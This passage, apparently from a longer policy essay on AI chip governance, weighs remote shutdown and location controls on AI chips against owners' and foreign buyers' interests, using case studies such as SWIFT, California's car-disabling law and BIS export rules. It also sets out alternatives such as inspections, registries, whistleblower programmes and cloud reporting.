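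Even an operator that is owned by its users and based abroad may have to comply with government demands. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by banks, carries payment messages around the world. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain its data, and the public learned of this only in 2006. SWIFT also cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under European sanctions.

### Limits on data

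The operator of a location server could record only whether each chip was in its approved region, delete the timing data after a few months and refuse requests unrelated to smuggling. A rental company that had never collected webcam pictures could not have misused them, so a ban on collecting data is safer than a ban on using it. But investigators sometimes need old records. Megaspeed bought its chips over nearly three years, and a server that deleted everything after 90 days would have kept few records from that period.

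Governments can also relax a purpose limit once the data look useful for something else, as Singapore did with its contact-tracing records. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy group, says that the Chip Security Act does not permit government surveillance. But the committee's version lets the Commerce Department record chips' locations and users. Rehman wants to make that record compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. Many people might support treaty verification, but it is a second use for the data, and Rehman proposed it before anyone had collected any.

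### Expiry, notice, appeal and compensation

A 2012 California law shows how procedure can limit the use of a remote switch. Dealers who both sell and finance a car must tell the buyer about the switch at the time of sale and give a final warning at least 48 hours before they disable the car. The buyer must still be able to start the car in an emergency for at least 24 hours after it is disabled. If Nevada had had the same rule, Mary Bolender could have driven her daughter to the hospital.

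Advance notice is a much bigger drawback if the controller is trying to halt a training run, because the run could continue until the warning period ended. A controller could instead stop the chips at once and give the owner a hearing within days. That would keep a mistaken shutdown from lasting long, but owners would still be exposed to short ones.

Compensation would help with short mistakes. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip per hour, wrongly shutting down 10,000 chips for a day would cost $480,000 in lost rent alone. A controller that had to pay this automatically would have a reason to check its records before shutting chips down. American owners could not count on winning compensation in court without a specific law. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that the government owed nothing to an arms importer whose permits it had revoked.

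Legislators can also give the power an expiry date, so that it ends unless they renew it. This works only if the effort falls on those who want to keep the power. Under the American repair exemptions, it falls on the owners, who have to defend their rights every three years. A government can also renew an emergency power by habit. If a chip's controls expired in the hardware, a smuggler could store chips until the date had passed.

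### Handing over control at the end of support

Humphries argues that when a company stops supporting a device, control should pass to its owner. The company could leave the device able to work locally, publish what other programmers need to write replacement software, or transfer its authority to a controller the owner has chosen. Either of the first two options would have saved the Revolv hub. Giving each device its own key, or requiring someone to press a button on it, would keep strangers from taking control. If a company plans none of this, it should tell buyers before the sale how long support will last and which functions may disappear afterward.

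Humphries limits the duty to devices that can do their main job without a continuing service from the vendor. An AI chip fits that description, since its need for an authoriser is a design choice. But letting its owner license it would end the control completely, and old chips remain useful. A hundred thousand H100s that their maker no longer supported could still complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month. Better algorithms would also let them train a more capable model than they could when they were new.

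Some compromises are possible. The authoriser could pass its duties to a successor, which would protect owners if it went bankrupt without removing the controls on the chips. It could unlock old chips for use in small clusters only, or buy them back. If each production batch had its own licensing key, the authoriser could publish a batch's key once those chips no longer mattered, and anyone could then issue permits for them. Publishing a key could not be reversed, so a cautious government would probably keep postponing it.

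### What consumer law has achieved

Disclosure rules are recent. Since April 2024, Britain has required makers of connected consumer products to state a minimum period for security updates. From December 2027, the European Union will require most makers to provide updates for at least five years and to tell buyers the end date. These rules let people avoid a bad deal, but they do not stop a controller from using a power it has disclosed.

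Repair laws go further because they give owners tools, and the American exemptions remove a legal threat to people who bypass locks, but both cover only some uses of the tether. Settlements like those with DesignerWare and Deere have changed the conduct of the companies that signed them, but they bound no other companies and usually came years after the harm.

In all these cases, a government or court made a company change its behaviour and had little to lose. With AI chips, the government may hold the control itself, or may have ordered the company to exercise it. It would then be much less eager to investigate.

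### Holding a government to its limits

American courts could do less about a government that misuses export controls than about a manufacturer that misuses its control over printers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and the usual route for challenging an agency in court. Owners can still bring constitutional claims, but the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security.

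The November rule shows how quickly the terms can change. BIS filed it for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies in Singapore and four other countries had three days to prepare for new licence requirements. BIS may have had good reason to hurry, since a long warning would have let smugglers stock up. But a company that had bought chips under the earlier rules could see that the government would keep a promise of notice only while it was convenient.

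Congress can hold hearings, withhold money and rewrite the law, though foreign owners cannot vote in American elections. A chipmaker could refuse an improper order, but Nvidia needs export licences from the government that would give the order.

Between rival powers, the threat of retaliation might do what courts cannot. Aarne and Petrie model two states that have agreed to limit AI development. Keeping the agreement has a value of 1. Let *W* be the value of winning an unrestricted race, *c* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and *q* the chance that whoever cheats first wins if it doesn't. Losing counts as 0. Neither state gains by cheating if

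*W* × (1 − *c*) × *q* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state should cheat only if cheating gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough, so the result depends heavily on the value of winning, which nobody can measure. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on checking are probably more stable than ones that chips enforce. A state whose own chips are unlocked can respond as soon as it detects cheating.

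Smaller countries have no comparable threat to make. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a leaked State Department letter warning 35 partner nations that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. A government that received it would have some reason to wonder whether its access to chips might become conditional too. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai already predicts that Washington may monitor how buyers use chips throughout their working lives.

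A foreign buyer therefore has most reason to trust limits that the United States cannot remove alone. A chip with no off-switch is fairly convincing if the buyer's engineers have inspected it and can refuse updates, and so is a shutdown rule that requires a signature from the buyer's own government. A clause in an American law or a promise from an American company is much less convincing, even if everyone involved is sincere, because the people in charge may change during the life of a chip.

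### Controls that need no tether

Governments could also avoid part of the problem by using methods that put no lasting link in the chip.

| Method | What it can replace | What it cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Location checks at known sites, and an off-switch if inspectors can cut the power | Frequent checks of thousands of sites |
| Registry of chips and owners | The list of where each chip should be | Evidence that the chip is there |
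| Customer checks | Refusing a permit to a suspicious buyer, if the check comes before the sale | Control over what the buyer does later |
| Whistleblower rewards | Some detection of secret sites and false owners | Regular coverage, or any means of stopping a chip |
| Cloud reporting | Metering of rented chips | Knowledge of chips that owners use themselves |

Inspections can start without new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none left. With physical access, inspectors could also limit traffic between groups of chips, called pods, without seeing any code. A pod of 128 chips, for instance, might have an outside link fast enough for it to answer users' questions but too slow for it to help train a large model efficiently.

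Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, auditors in data centres and chip factories would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were at inspected sites. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. The remaining 1.5% would be equivalent to 30,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over three months. A tether wouldn't necessarily restrict chips at a secret site, because their owners may have already disabled it.

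CNAS (2025) suggested that BIS create a registry by using its existing powers to require a notification whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. Inspectors would then know what to look for, but the registry would include only sales reported by honest sellers, since smugglers would not report theirs.

Customer checks have a similar weakness. American licences for sales to China require the seller to identify later users and restrict resale. The Institute for Security and Technology considers it structurally very difficult to verify how a buyer in China will use chips, because shell companies hide the real owner and China's policy of combining civilian and military research blurs the difference between the two. C4ADS found that restricted chips still reached China through universities, among other routes.

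Whistleblowers can reveal what a check of paperwork misses. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 50 people know about a hidden data centre and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 64%. If only five know, the chance is less than 10%. A state can also threaten whistleblowers' families, and a reward may not outweigh that threat.

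Cloud reporting is the best substitute where a location check is useless, as with rented chips. A cloud company would report who its customers are and roughly how much computing power they use. It already needs much of that information to bill them.

Registries, customer checks and inspections also give governments power over owners. Officials can leak a registry or send inspectors to harass a company they dislike. But nobody can use a registry or a customer check to stop thousands of installed chips overnight. An inspector would have to go to the building to stop them, and the owner would at least know who had done it.
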